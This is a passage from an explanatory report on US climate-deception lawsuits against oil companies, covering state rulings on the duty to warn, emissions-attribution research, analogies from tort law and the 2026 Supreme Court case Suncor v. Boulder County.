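Killough wrote almost as little as Booth about the duty itself. He would have let the negligent-warning claims continue "insofar as those claims are localized", if the plaintiffs could plausibly allege that the companies knew of the risks and hid or misrepresented them. He agreed that no company has a duty to warn every user worldwide, and thought such a duty would violate due process and go beyond what anyone can foresee. He would have dismissed the strict-liability warning claims, because fossil fuels are lawful and widely used products that do not generally give rise to strict liability. He did not explain how a local duty would get around *Gourdine*, and he did not discuss *Valentine* or *Doe*.

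He also left it unclear what has to be local. The duty could be to warn customers in Maryland. A court could enforce that duty without governing conduct elsewhere, but breaching it caused almost no damage. Booth had already observed that different labels in Maryland would have been "but a drop in the bucket". The duty could instead be to protect the people of Maryland from flooding by warning customers everywhere. Damages for breaching that duty could pay for a sea wall, but it would require a company to warn the whole world, which is very close to the duty Killough rejected.

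Hawaii's judges did not have to rule on the duty to warn, because the companies' appeal there did not contest it. Like Killough, Recktenwald treated the companies' marketing as the wrong, and he left for trial the question of whether the long chain of events from advertisement to flood established causation. Booth had the same worry about that chain, but her court treated it as part of a question of law, which a judge can decide before anyone produces documents. Honolulu may still lose if it cannot show how much flooding the companies' silence caused, but Baltimore will not get to present evidence on that question.

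### Is the number of people a good reason?

Booth's concern about manageable limits is serious. If a company owes a duty to everyone, everyone it harms may be able to sue, and their claims could total far more than its assets or its share of the blame. The first plaintiffs to win might take all the money. Justice Gould, who joined Booth's opinion in full, added that tort law presupposes harm that courts can trace to discrete acts by discrete actors.

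But the usual test of negligence points the other way. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required when its cost is less than the expected harm it would prevent. For a warning that protects *n* people, this can be written as

*B < n × p × L*

where *B* is the cost of the warning, *p* is the chance that it would save any one person from harm, and *L* is that person's loss. A printed warning costs about the same whether it protects ten people or ten million, so each additional person makes the case for giving it stronger. If a large enough *n* removes the duty altogether, a company that endangers one street has to warn people and a company that endangers every street does not.

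A large group is also different from an indeterminate one. A company that makes faulty brakes can be liable to any pedestrian the car hits, even though it can't know in advance who that will be. Courts accept this because cars hit few of the pedestrians they endanger. Climate change harms many people at once, so the difficulty is the number of claims. Judges could deal with that more directly by limiting who may sue or how much they may recover. The Maryland plaintiffs were only two cities and a county, but the United States has tens of thousands of local governments, and most of them could claim similar harm from heat or floods.

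Maryland considered a more practical test in *Georgia-Pacific v. Farrar* (2013), in which a woman had become ill from asbestos dust on her grandfather's work clothes. The manufacturer argued that a duty to warn should depend partly on its ability to identify and reasonably warn everyone who might be at risk. It won, largely because the judges saw no practical way that a warning in the late 1960s could have protected her. Oil companies would struggle to argue that they could not reach the public, since Mobil paid for space in the New York Times for years. They could more plausibly argue that people would have kept driving even if warned.

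Billions of separate decisions to burn fuel lie between a missing warning and a flooded street in Baltimore, and nobody knows how many of them a warning would have changed. This is a better argument for Maryland's result than the number of people endangered. Booth gave this kind of reason when she rejected the trespass claim, calling the link between the companies and the rain "far too attenuated". In her four sentences on the duty to warn, she relied instead on the size of the world's population.

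## What research can trace to one company, and what it cannot

Scientists can estimate much of what happened after people burned the fuel, but nobody can count the decisions a warning would have changed. Attribution research estimates how much of a change in climate, an event or a loss is due to human emissions, or to one company's share of them. For a single company, researchers ask how different the climate would be if its emissions had never entered the air. They do not trace particular emissions to a particular harm, which is the link Judge Armstrong wanted in *Kivalina*.

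### From production records to emissions

Researchers first have to decide how much carbon belongs to each company. Heede (2013), in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*, estimated this for 90 large producers of fossil fuels and cement. Fifty were investor-owned companies, 31 were state-owned, and nine were current or former centrally planned states. Heede collected yearly production figures, the earliest from 1854, from annual reports, regulatory filings and company histories. He then converted each quantity of coal, oil and gas into the carbon dioxide it would release. He subtracted fuel that ends up in things like road oil and fertiliser (about 8 percent of oil products) and added the gas that producers flare, vent or leak. When one company had bought another, he counted the acquired company's production as the buyer's.

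The 90 producers accounted for 63 percent of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010. Half of their emissions came from 1986 onward, after Exxon's scientists had made most of their early forecasts. That helps plaintiffs, who need emissions that came after the companies knew of the danger. But state-owned companies and planned economies, which are much harder for an American city to sue than Exxon, produced about two-thirds of the 90 producers' total. The ten largest investor-owned companies produced only 15.8 percent of the world's industrial emissions.

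Heede's figures are rough for the early decades, when many records are missing, and he often had to apply industry averages to individual companies. He thinks the gaps mostly make his totals too low. A lawyer for the companies would probably spend more time on his choice to assign emissions to the fuel's producer. The same emissions could be assigned to the motorist who burned the fuel or the country where it was burned, and no measurement can show which assignment is right.

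### From one company's emissions to lost income

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, extended the calculation to economic losses. They took emissions for 111 companies from the Carbon Majors database, which grew out of Heede's work, and estimated how much the extreme heat due to each company's emissions cost the world economy from 1991 to 2020.

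1. They ran a simple climate model called FaIR with all the world's emissions, then ran it again without the carbon dioxide and methane from Chevron's fuel. The gap between the two runs is Chevron's contribution to global warming. They repeated this about 1,000 times with different plausible settings, and the average was 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020.
2. A global average does not describe the weather anywhere in particular. They used 80 simulations from full-scale climate models to estimate how much the five hottest days of the year warm in each region as the planet warms.
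3. They converted the extra heat into lost income, using a statistical relationship between past hot spells and economic growth. In tropical regions, growth falls by more than one percentage point when the five hottest days are one degree hotter. The effect is modest in temperate regions, and growth recovers after two or three years.
4. They calculated each region's income with and without Chevron's emissions, 10,000 times over, and took the difference.

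The last step amounts to a subtraction:

*Loss due to the company = income without its emissions − income with them*

These are the results for the five largest emitters.

| Company | Global losses from extreme heat, 1991–2020 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion | $0.85–3.64 trillion |
| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion | $0.83–3.55 trillion |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion | $0.79–3.57 trillion |
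| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion | $0.77–3.43 trillion |
| BP | $1.45 trillion | $0.59–2.60 trillion |

All 111 companies together cost the world $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. For each of the five companies in the table, even the 99 percent range excludes zero. But the top of Chevron's range is more than four times the bottom, so the evidence that its emissions did some damage is much firmer than any estimate of the amount.

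Estimates for single heatwaves are less certain. Callahan and Mankin attribute $28.8 billion of losses from the 2012 American heatwave to Chevron, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, the range is from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion, so Chevron's emissions may have done no net damage there. These figures apply an average worldwide relationship to one place in one year, and a city suing over one disaster would have to justify doing that.

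The answer also depends on the year from which emissions are counted. An emitter responsible for 5 percent of the world's emissions since 1850 caused $4.2 trillion in heat losses. For a 5 percent share of emissions since 1977, the figure is $3.3 trillion, and since 1990 it is $2.5 trillion. Scientists can calculate the losses from each date, but a court has to choose which one to use. In a failure-to-warn suit, the natural choice is the year when the company should have begun warning people, which the parties will dispute.

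The paper has two limits that matter a lot for the American suits. It covers only heat, while Honolulu and Baltimore complain largely about water. Callahan and Mankin acknowledge that studying a city's spending to adapt to rising seas would take other methods, and they cite a study of Hurricane Sandy that used flood models and property records. Their scenario without Chevron's emissions also assumes that nobody else sells the missing oil and nobody is poorer for lack of energy. That is a reasonable way to isolate the physical effect of the emissions, but it does not describe what would have happened if Chevron had shut down, let alone if it had warned its customers.

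The pair write that the scientific case for climate liability is "closed". That is defensible for claims about emissions, but American plaintiffs mostly stopped bringing those after 2012. They now have to prove what effect the companies' statements and omissions had.

### Two hundred heatwaves

A second *Nature* paper, *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, appeared that September. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) took 226 heatwaves recorded in a disaster database between 2000 and 2023, and kept 213 after statistical checks. For each one, they averaged the temperature over the reported dates and area. They used weather records and climate models to estimate how the chance of such heat changes as the planet warms, and compared the chance at the time with the chance in the climate of 1850–1900. Then they used OSCAR, another simple climate model,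 to work out how much each of 180 fossil-fuel and cement producers had warmed the planet, and divided the extra heat in each heatwave among them accordingly.

Climate change made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely. The typical heatwave of 2000–2009 was about 20 times more likely than it would have been before industrialisation, and the typical one of 2010–2019 was about 200 times more likely. The 180 producers contributed about half of the extra heat. Fourteen of them, including ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP and Shell, contributed about as much as the other 166 combined.

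Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, according to Carbon Brief's *Study links world’s top oil and gas firms*. Even the emissions of Elgaugol, a Russian coal company and the smallest producer in the database, made 16 of them at least 10,000 times more likely.

These ratios are easy to misread. Suppose a heatwave had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in any year before industrialisation, and a little warming raised this to one in 100,000. It would be 10,000 times more likely but still very unlikely. The ratios also use the preindustrial climate as their baseline, whereas the usual legal test removes only the defendant's conduct from the world as it was. Without Elgaugol's emissions but with everyone else's, the same heatwaves would have been almost as likely and almost as hot. Saudi Aramco, one of the largest emitters, made the heatwaves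 hotter by an average of only 0.04°C. A plaintiff's lawyer could cite the 10,000-fold increase and a defence lawyer the 0.04°C, both from the same research.

These estimates are also very uncertain. Quilcaille and colleagues estimate that climate change made the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest 3.1°C hotter, with a range of 1.4 to 5.1°C. Their central estimate is that it made the heatwave over 10,000 times more likely, but the low end of the range is seven times. The database lists only nine heatwaves in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. The researchers also left out aerosols, the fine particles that burning fossil fuels releases, which cool the climate overall. Including them would reduce the fossil-fuel sector's contribution by about 10 percent. The researchers did not estimate deaths or economic losses from the heat.

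### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a flood costs a city $100 million, and that warming has raised the yearly chance of such a flood from 0.7 percent to 1 percent. A common method treats the added risk as the share of the damage due to warming:

*w = 1 − (risk without warming ÷ risk with warming) = 1 − (0.7 ÷ 1.0) = 0.3*

Suppose also that one oil company's fuel accounts for 2 percent of the emissions behind the warming, and that honest warnings would have prevented 10 percent of the company's share. The damages are then

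*D = C × w × s × h*

where *C* is the cost of the flood, *w* the share due to warming, *s* the company's share of emissions and *h* the share of those emissions that honest warnings would have prevented. This gives $100 million × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.1, or $60,000.

The first three factors come to $600,000, and research can supply all of them. Engineers and accountants can work out the cost of the flood, and attribution researchers can estimate the other two factors, though with wide margins of error. Those estimates rely on the rough assumption that damage rises in proportion to emissions. The assumption fails when a flood just tops a sea wall, because the last few centimetres cause nearly all the damage.

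The award depends entirely on *h*, which the research does not help estimate. Carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether or not the company that sold the fuel told the truth about it.

| Share of the company's emissions that warnings would have prevented | Damages |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | Nothing |
| 1 percent | $6,000 |
| 10 percent | $60,000 |
| 50 percent | $300,000 |

Even this table may be based on the wrong question. If one company had warned its customers while its competitors kept quiet, some drivers would have bought their fuel from the competitors instead, and total emissions would hardly have changed. But the plaintiffs accuse the companies of acting together. A joint campaign that confused the public would have increased sales of everyone's fuel, including Saudi Aramco's. If it raised the emissions behind the warming by 5 percent, it caused $1.5 million of the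 flood damage, more than twice as much as all of the one company's fuel did. A court that held each member responsible for the whole campaign could therefore award more than the company's share of emissions would suggest. The right award could be close to zero or surprisingly large, and a jury can't use climate science to decide which.

### Justice Gould's objection

In the Maryland case, Justice Gould wrote a three-page concurrence about this missing number. It is the strongest judicial statement of the problem so far.

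He divided the alleged deception into two kinds. One was advertising, such as BP's "Beyond Petroleum" slogan and Exxon's promotion of algae biofuels while it spent 0.2 percent of its capital on low-carbon energy. The other was a campaign, lasting decades, to mislead Congress and regulators and so prevent stricter emissions controls. Total emissions depend on both what regulators allow and what consumers choose within those limits. To calculate damages, a jury would therefore have to settle several questions in order:

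- what Congress would have enacted and the EPA would have required if the companies had been honest;
- how those rules would have changed emissions around the world;
- how consumers would have behaved under them;
- what difference all this would have made to the climate, and then to Baltimore, Annapolis and Anne Arundel County.

Gould thought a jury could not do this without "rank speculation". The EPA has scientists and economists and can revise its conclusions as evidence changes, whereas a jury decides once, using only the evidence the two sides chose to present.

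A US Senate vote shows how hard the first question is. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto negotiations, the Senate resolved 95–0 that the country should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing nations or would seriously harm the American economy. Some senators may have been influenced by the industry's campaign of doubt. Others worried about Chinese competition or jobs in coal towns, and would have voted the same way even if every oil company had endorsed the science. No expert can test how the Senate would have voted without the campaign, and American climate policy is only part of the world's.

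His objection is weaker against the advertising claims. He wrote that people who bought Shell's fuel chose among options regulators had already defined. The same is true of people who take prescription drugs, yet juries still decide whether a better label would have changed what a doctor prescribed. A plaintiff could drop the claim about lawmakers and sue only over the advertising's effect on buyers. The jury's task would then be manageable, but the damages would probably be much smaller.

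Justice Killough, who dissented from most of Booth's ruling, agreed with Gould that the proof would be difficult, but unlike Gould he thought the plaintiffs should have a chance to attempt it. In a footnote he called causation "a demanding standard" and said plaintiffs would have to show which companies' products caused which part of the harm. He thought those requirements would keep the litigation within bounds without a ruling that federal law barred the claims.

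### The plaintiffs' reply from other mass harms

The plaintiffs first answer that the law does not require so exact a reconstruction. They rely on the substantial-factor test, under which a contribution need only be more than trivial. The test became important in asbestos litigation. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker had breathed asbestos dust from several manufacturers' products over more than 30 years, and nobody could tell whose fibres had made him ill. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturers for failing to warn him, because the jury could find that each had contributed to his illness.

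This helps a city answer the argument that its streets would have flooded without Exxon. It helps less in showing what a warning would have changed. Borel himself could have worn a respirator if the manufacturers had warned him, and many states now presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning. In a climate case, billions of fuel users needed the warning, and the city was mostly not one of them. It's also unclear how someone with no other way to get to work would have followed a warning.

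Tobacco is a closer comparison, since the cigarette companies also spent decades casting doubt on science they privately accepted. In the 1990s, states sued them for the cost of treating sick smokers, using statistics to estimate how much of their medical spending was due to smoking. The companies agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement shows that such suits can succeed as a strategy, but it did not establish how a court should separate the effect of the deception from the effect of cigarettes that people would have smoked anyway. Florida's Supreme Court took a strict view of that question in *Prentice v. R.J. Reynolds* (2022), holding that a smoker's estate suing for fraudulent concealment had to prove that the smoker had relied on a misleading statement, and that evidence of the industry's long campaign was not enough by itself.

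The opioid cases come closest to tracing public expense to misleading marketing. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge found after a trial that Johnson & Johnson's misleading promotion of opioids had helped cause the state's addiction crisis, and ordered the company to pay $465 million. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. Still, the trial shows that a factfinder can trace harm to marketing through the decisions of thousands of doctors. Opioid plaintiffs can compare doctors whom sales representatives visited often with doctors they seldom visited. Climate plaintiffs have no comparison group as good, because the campaign of doubt ran in national newspapers and allegedly affected fuel use worldwide.

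Their best answer to Gould may come from antitrust law. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the owners of a Chicago cinema accused film distributors of conspiring to keep new films from them. Nobody could know what the cinema would have earned in a fair market. The Supreme Court let the jury make a reasonable estimate, and said that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of the uncertainty its wrong created. By the same reasoning, an oil company should not escape liability just because its deception was so widespread that nobody can observe a world without it.

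This is a good argument about the amount of damages, but courts are stricter about whether the wrong did any damage at all. A climate plaintiff would first have to show that honest warnings would have reduced emissions enough to matter. Historians of climate policy, marketing experts and economists could testify about that. The company documents would also help, since managers presumably paid for the campaign because they expected it to work. No trial in an American climate-deception case has tested any of this evidence, including the attribution research.

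### Market-share liability

Plaintiffs sometimes can't show which of several companies made the product that hurt them. California's Supreme Court faced this problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Pregnant women had taken DES, a synthetic hormone sold by many companies, and some of their daughters developed cancer years later, when few families could prove who had made the pills. The court allowed a daughter to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it had not made the pills her mother took.

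Market-share liability seems well suited to carbon dioxide, which is the same gas whoever sold the fuel. Attribution research also gives each company's share more precisely than old pharmacy records did for DES. Yet many states have rejected market-share liability or confined it to DES, and courts have mostly refused to extend it to asbestos, partly because some asbestos products are much more dangerous than others. Callahan and Mankin expect courts may hesitate to use it for climate damage in place of the traditional test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant.

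Market-share liability would also address a slightly different problem from the one climate plaintiffs have. Each daughter had been harmed by one company's pills and could not tell whose, whereas every oil company's fuel contributed to the warming that flooded the city. The city needs a way to divide the damages among the companies, and market shares could provide one. But this would limit what the city could collect, since each company would pay only for its own share and most state-owned producers would be missing from the case.

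The bigger difference is in the wrong alleged. The DES plaintiffs claimed that the drug should not have been sold to pregnant women as it was, so every sale was part of the wrong. Honolulu accepts that companies may sell fuel if they are honest about it, so only the extra sales that deception caused count. In the worked example, market share gives a value for *s* but not for *h*.

### A German court accepts a 0.38 percent share

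In May 2025, Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* reported that no climate lawsuit anywhere had resulted in liability damages. Four weeks later, a court in Hamm, Germany, ruled in the case that had come closest to doing so.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a share of a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a glacial lake called Palcacocha. He sued the German power company RWE in 2015, alleging that its emissions had helped melt the glaciers that feed the lake, and that a flood could destroy his home. RWE was responsible for about 0.38 percent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, so he asked it to pay 0.38 percent of the cost of protecting the property. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, that came to roughly €17,000, which implies a total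 cost of about €4.5 million.

A lower court dismissed the suit in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court considered what would happen without RWE's emissions and found no causation. The judges in Hamm disagreed. After a visit to Huaraz in 2022 and hearings in 2025, they rejected most of the company's legal defences.

RWE argued that its 0.38 percent share was too small to matter. The judges replied that when a harm has many causes, a court must compare each contribution with the others, not just look at the percentage, and by one ranking RWE was the 42nd largest of the world's major carbon producers. They also held that a company of its size could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal might melt glaciers. RWE's government permits did not help it, because permission to run a power plant does not oblige a neighbour, in this case one in Peru, to put up with damage from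 it.

Lliuya still lost, on May 28, 2025. Court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood threatening his property within 30 years at about 1 percent. His own experts wanted to multiply that by two to four because the warming climate is making the mountainsides less stable. The judges thought the 1 percent figure already included this effect, and said that even a risk just under 5 percent would be too low to support his claim. RWE (2025) said the attempt to create a precedent had failed, and warned that liability for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

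The judges accepted proportional responsibility only in principle. They found that Lliuya's claim would be valid if his allegations were true, as Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) explains, but dismissed it because the danger to his house was too small. They did not have to decide whether science could prove the links from RWE's emissions to the lake, a point that Vieira de Castro also makes. The ruling is therefore little evidence of how the 2025 attribution papers would fare in court.

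Lliuya's claim against RWE was also much simpler. German property law let him sue over the interference with his property itself, even though RWE ran its power plants legally, so he did not have to show that RWE had deceived anyone or what would have changed if it had been honest. To calculate his claim, he needed only a cost and RWE's share of emissions. American cities gave up this simpler claim when they began suing over deception instead of emissions.

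## 2026: the Supreme Court considers whether state law can apply at all

American cities sued over deception in the hope of avoiding the federal rules that had ended the emissions suits. The Supreme Court is now considering whether this approach avoids them. On February 23, 2026, it agreed to hear the oil companies' appeal from the Colorado ruling that had let Boulder's case continue, and it heard argument in *Suncor v. Boulder County* on October 5. The docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* showed no ruling as of November 12. KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reported on the day of the argument that an opinion was several months away, and a lawyers' guide on Mondaq predicts one by mid-2027.

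In *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court is considering two questions. The companies asked whether federal law rules out state-law claims for injuries allegedly caused by the effect of greenhouse gases on the global climate. The justices added the question of whether they have jurisdiction to hear the case.

### Whether the appeal came too early

Boulder at first waived its right to oppose the companies' petition, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Jenner & Block reports that Boulder later filed an opposition brief arguing that the Court lacked jurisdiction.

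By statute, the Supreme Court may review only final judgments from a state's highest court. Colorado's justices had sent Boulder's case back to the trial judge, and state judges could still dismiss it under Colorado law, as Maryland's judges did with the climate suits there. If they did, the Supreme Court would have decided a major constitutional question in a case whose claims Colorado law never recognised.

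The companies have two arguments that the U.S. Supreme Court can review the case before it ends. First, they can describe the special proceeding that took them to the Colorado Supreme Court mid-case as a separate lawsuit that has ended. Boulder considers it an ordinary mid-case appeal. Second, they can cite *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), which listed situations where the Court will treat an unfinished case as final. One of them requires that the state court has settled the federal issue, that a reversal would end the case, and that waiting could seriously erode a federal policy.

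At the argument, Justice Jackson asked why the Court shouldn't wait until the Colorado courts had finished. Kannon Shanmugam, arguing for the companies, replied that they faced dozens of suits seeking billions of dollars and urgently needed an answer (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). This practical complaint also helps the companies argue that waiting would harm federal policy.

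The Constitution also requires the companies to show an injury. This requirement, called standing, usually limits plaintiffs, but it applies to the companies here because they are asking a federal court for help. When Justice Sotomayor asked what the injury was, Shanmugam acknowledged that so far it was only the cost of defending the case. The Court has accepted appeals from defendants whom a state ruling directly harmed, such as the mining companies in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), whose leases a state court had put in danger. Legal fees are a weaker injury, since every defendant who loses a motion to dismiss has to keep paying lawyers.

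Justice Thomas also asked both sides about jurisdiction, so the doubts were not confined to the liberal justices.

### The argument from the Constitution's structure

The companies' broadest argument does not depend on any statute. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The states are equals, so none may impose its law on what people do in the others.
2. Greenhouse gases from every state and country mix in the atmosphere. A Colorado award for the damage they do therefore penalises conduct all over the world.
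3. Federal common law governed interstate pollution for this reason, and the Clean Air Act did not give the states a new power when it displaced that law.

Judge Sullivan reasoned similarly in *City of New York*, relying mainly on federal common law. The companies now argue that the Constitution itself requires that result. Shanmugam told Justice Gorsuch that under the Constitution's structure "federal law and only federal law can apply".

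Justice Kagan asked him, "Where's the text for that, where's the support for that?" She also wanted a precedent. Her demand was fair, because no clause of the Constitution deals with pollution or with torts that cross state lines. The companies' best reply is probably that the Court has enforced unwritten limits on states before. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), it relied on the Constitution's structure and history to hold that a state cannot be sued in another state's courts without its consent.

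Boulder answers that the old federal common law was narrower than the companies claim, and that states have always applied their own tort law to outsiders who injure people within their borders. Chief Justice Roberts raised this point too, observing that conduct may affect "many states, all of the states", and that courts still often let injured people sue where they live. Drug companies regularly face such suits, since a misleading label written in New Jersey can lead to lawsuits in fifty states.

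Each side can cite a Supreme Court precedent on out-of-state conduct. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), which helps Boulder, the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all of the pigs lived outside California. The decision rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects in other states. But it concerned goods sold in California, and most of the fuel behind Boulder's losses never entered Colorado. The companies can cite *BMW v. Gore* (1996), in which the Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker for conduct that was lawful in other states. But *Gore* was about punitive damages, and it left states free to compensate their own residents.

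Jackson suggested that the companies' principle was "very close to a causation test", which a state court could apply once it had heard the facts. Few people would object to a Colorado court hearing a case against a Kansas refinery that had poisoned a Colorado well. Boulder's claim seems different because the fuel was burned everywhere and each company contributed only a little to each local loss. Those are good reasons to doubt that Boulder can prove its case, but they are not obviously reasons why Colorado has no power to hear it.

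*Amy Coney Barrett calls oil companies' arguments 'slippery' in climate suit* (Patteson, 2026) reports criticism from a conservative justice as well. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA, told Drugmand that the companies' broadest theory "had a bad day". Pat Parenteau, an emeritus professor at Vermont Law and Graduate School, thought Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson rejected it and that the other justices were hard to read.

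### The argument from the Clean Air Act

The companies could still win on statutory grounds if the Court rejects their constitutional argument. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reported that the justices seemed reluctant to find the suits unconstitutional but questioned whether they could be sustained.

The companies' statutory argument, which they draw from *Ouellette*, the Lake Champlain case, is that the Clean Air Act leaves decisions about emissions to the EPA and the state where the source is located. A Colorado jury that made companies pay for emissions from Texas would, they argue, be adding its own judgment about how much pollution is too much.

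Justice Kavanaugh returned several times to the cases on air and water pollution and suggested that Boulder was running into a "wall of precedents". When the Court refused in April 2023 to hear an earlier appeal in Boulder's case, he was the only justice who noted that he would have taken it.

Boulder argues, as Hawaii's judges accepted, that the Clean Air Act does not deal with how companies market fuel. It also argues that judges should not presume that the Act overrides state law. Boulder can take some encouragement from *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a recent Supreme Court case about pesticide warnings. As the law firm Cleary Gottlieb summarises it, the Court held that the preemption clause in the federal pesticide statute governs whether failure-to-warn claims can proceed, and that the EPA's approval of a label is not decisive by itself. The Clean Air Act has no clause about warnings on fuel,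 but the companies rely on implied preemption, which a court can find without a clause. *Durnell* therefore helps Boulder only indirectly.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what Boulder is suing over. Its lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices, "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers." Kagan seemed open to this at first, noting that the misrepresentation claims resembled those against tobacco and opioid companies. Later she suggested that Boulder's theory depended on holding the defendants responsible for "excessive emissions".

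Boulder's remaining claims make Russell's task difficult. Boulder also sued under Colorado's consumer-protection statute, but the trial judge dismissed that claim in June 2024. The judge found that Boulder had identified no misleading statement from the four years before it sued and had not described the deception specifically enough for such a claim. Boulder was allowed to try again, but the claim was not part of the case that reached Colorado's highest court. Honolulu's narrower suit would have been a stronger test of the deception theory.

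### The federal government changes sides

In March 2023, under President Biden, the Justice Department advised the Supreme Court not to hear the companies' earlier appeal. It argued that the appeals judges had "correctly declined to recharacterize" Boulder's state-law claims as federal ones, because the Clean Air Act had displaced any federal common law on the subject. In December 2024, the department also advised against hearing the Honolulu case.

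The Trump administration took the opposite side in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* (2025). The Court had not asked for the brief, and the law firm Beveridge & Diamond calls filing one without a request very unusual. The administration warned that under the Colorado ruling "every locality in the country could sue essentially anyone in the world", according to Fortune (2026). It supports both of the companies' main arguments, and the Court later gave its lawyers time to argue alongside the companies in October.

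The two positions do not contradict each other outright, because the 2023 brief concerned which court should hear the case, and a state court can decide that federal law bars a claim. But that brief treated the displaced federal common law as gone, whereas the government now argues that the constitutional reasons behind it still prevent state law from applying.

The administration also tried to stop new suits before they began. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to act against state climate laws and lawsuits. On April 30 the Justice Department sued Hawaii and Michigan, which were both planning to sue oil companies, and the next day it sued New York and Vermont over laws that charge such companies for past emissions. Hawaii filed its own suit against the industry on May 1 anyway. (This is separate from Honolulu's suit, which dates from 2020.)

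A federal judge dismissed the case against Hawaii in April 2026 for lack of standing, which had also defeated Kivalina. The judge did not decide whether federal law bars Hawaii's claims, and the oil companies can raise that defence in state court.

### The EPA withdraws its finding

In December 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which required it to regulate emissions from new vehicles. It published its withdrawal of that finding on February 18, 2026, five days before the Supreme Court agreed to hear Boulder's case. The agency also said it had no power under the Clean Air Act to regulate these gases to address climate change.

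This is awkward for the government's lawyers. In its 2025 litigation against the states, the Justice Department argued that states had to stay out because Congress gave the EPA "the authority to determine whether and how to regulate greenhouse gas emissions", as Legal Newsline quotes it.

If the agency is right about its powers and the companies are right about preemption, only Congress can act, as Justice Killough objected in the Maryland case.

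The companies have several replies. Justice Ginsburg held in *American Electric Power* that displacement depends on whether Congress gave the EPA the decision, not on what the agency does with it. *Massachusetts v. EPA* held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and the EPA cannot overrule it. The withdrawn finding concerned vehicles, and the Act has separate provisions for power plants. The constitutional argument does not depend on the Act, which may be one reason Shanmugam led with it.

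Ginsburg, though, was describing an agency that might decline to use a power, whereas the EPA denies having it. If a court agrees with the EPA, the reason for displacing federal common law would largely disappear, and states could try again to sue power companies over their emissions, the type of claim the energy industry defeated in 2011.

A gap in the law does not by itself prove that state suits may fill it, and the Ninth Circuit accepted a similar gap in Kivalina's case. The objection is stronger as evidence of what Congress intended. It is hard to believe that Congress meant the Clean Air Act to protect companies from state tort law on a subject that the EPA says the Act does not cover. The withdrawal came up at the October argument, but the justices spent little time on it.

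### How many suits are waiting

More than two dozen similar suits were pending when the case was argued, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). Middlesex County, New Jersey, had filed one the week before. On September 2, *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (Climate Solutions News, 2026) noted that in nine years of litigation, no suit seeking damages for climate change or alleging a failure to warn about it had reached trial.

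The federal government's figure of 60 counts the states and localities that have sued. Several of them often share one case, so subtracting the number of pending suits from 60 would not show how many have ended. At least four suits had lost on appeal by October 2026: New York City's federal suit in 2021 and the three Maryland suits in March 2026. Trial judges had dismissed at least four more since the start of 2025, though an appeal could still revive those suits.

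### Eight justices and five possible results

Only eight justices heard the argument. On September 28, the Court's clerk told the lawyers in a one-sentence letter that Justice Alito would not continue to participate (Harris, 2026). The clerk gave no reason, but Drugmand reported that Alito owns stock in ConocoPhillips. ConocoPhillips is not a defendant in Boulder's case, though other governments have sued it over the same conduct.

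Alito had also stayed out of the 2023 appeal. The February 2026 order agreeing to hear the case did not mention any justice's absence (Columbia Law School, 2026), so he probably took part in that decision. His withdrawal hurts the companies, since observers expected him to vote for them. The companies still need five votes, now from eight justices instead of nine.

| Result | Boulder | Other suits for climate damage | Suits only over deceptive marketing |
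|---|---|---|---|
| No jurisdiction | Returns to Colorado's courts | Continue, with state courts still divided | No change |
| Clean Air Act preempts | Loses most or all of its case | Mostly end, unless the ruling spares deception claims | Probably survive |
| Constitution bars | Loses | End | Probably survive |
| Colorado ruling affirmed | Continues | Continue where state law allows | Survive |
| 4–4 tie | Continues | Continue, with state courts still divided | No change |

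A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction would delay the answer, perhaps for years. Other cases would continue much as if the Court had not taken this one, according to the Center for Climate Integrity, an advocacy group that supports the suits. The companies could return to the Court after a final judgment, but by then a jury might have heard evidence of the alleged deception.

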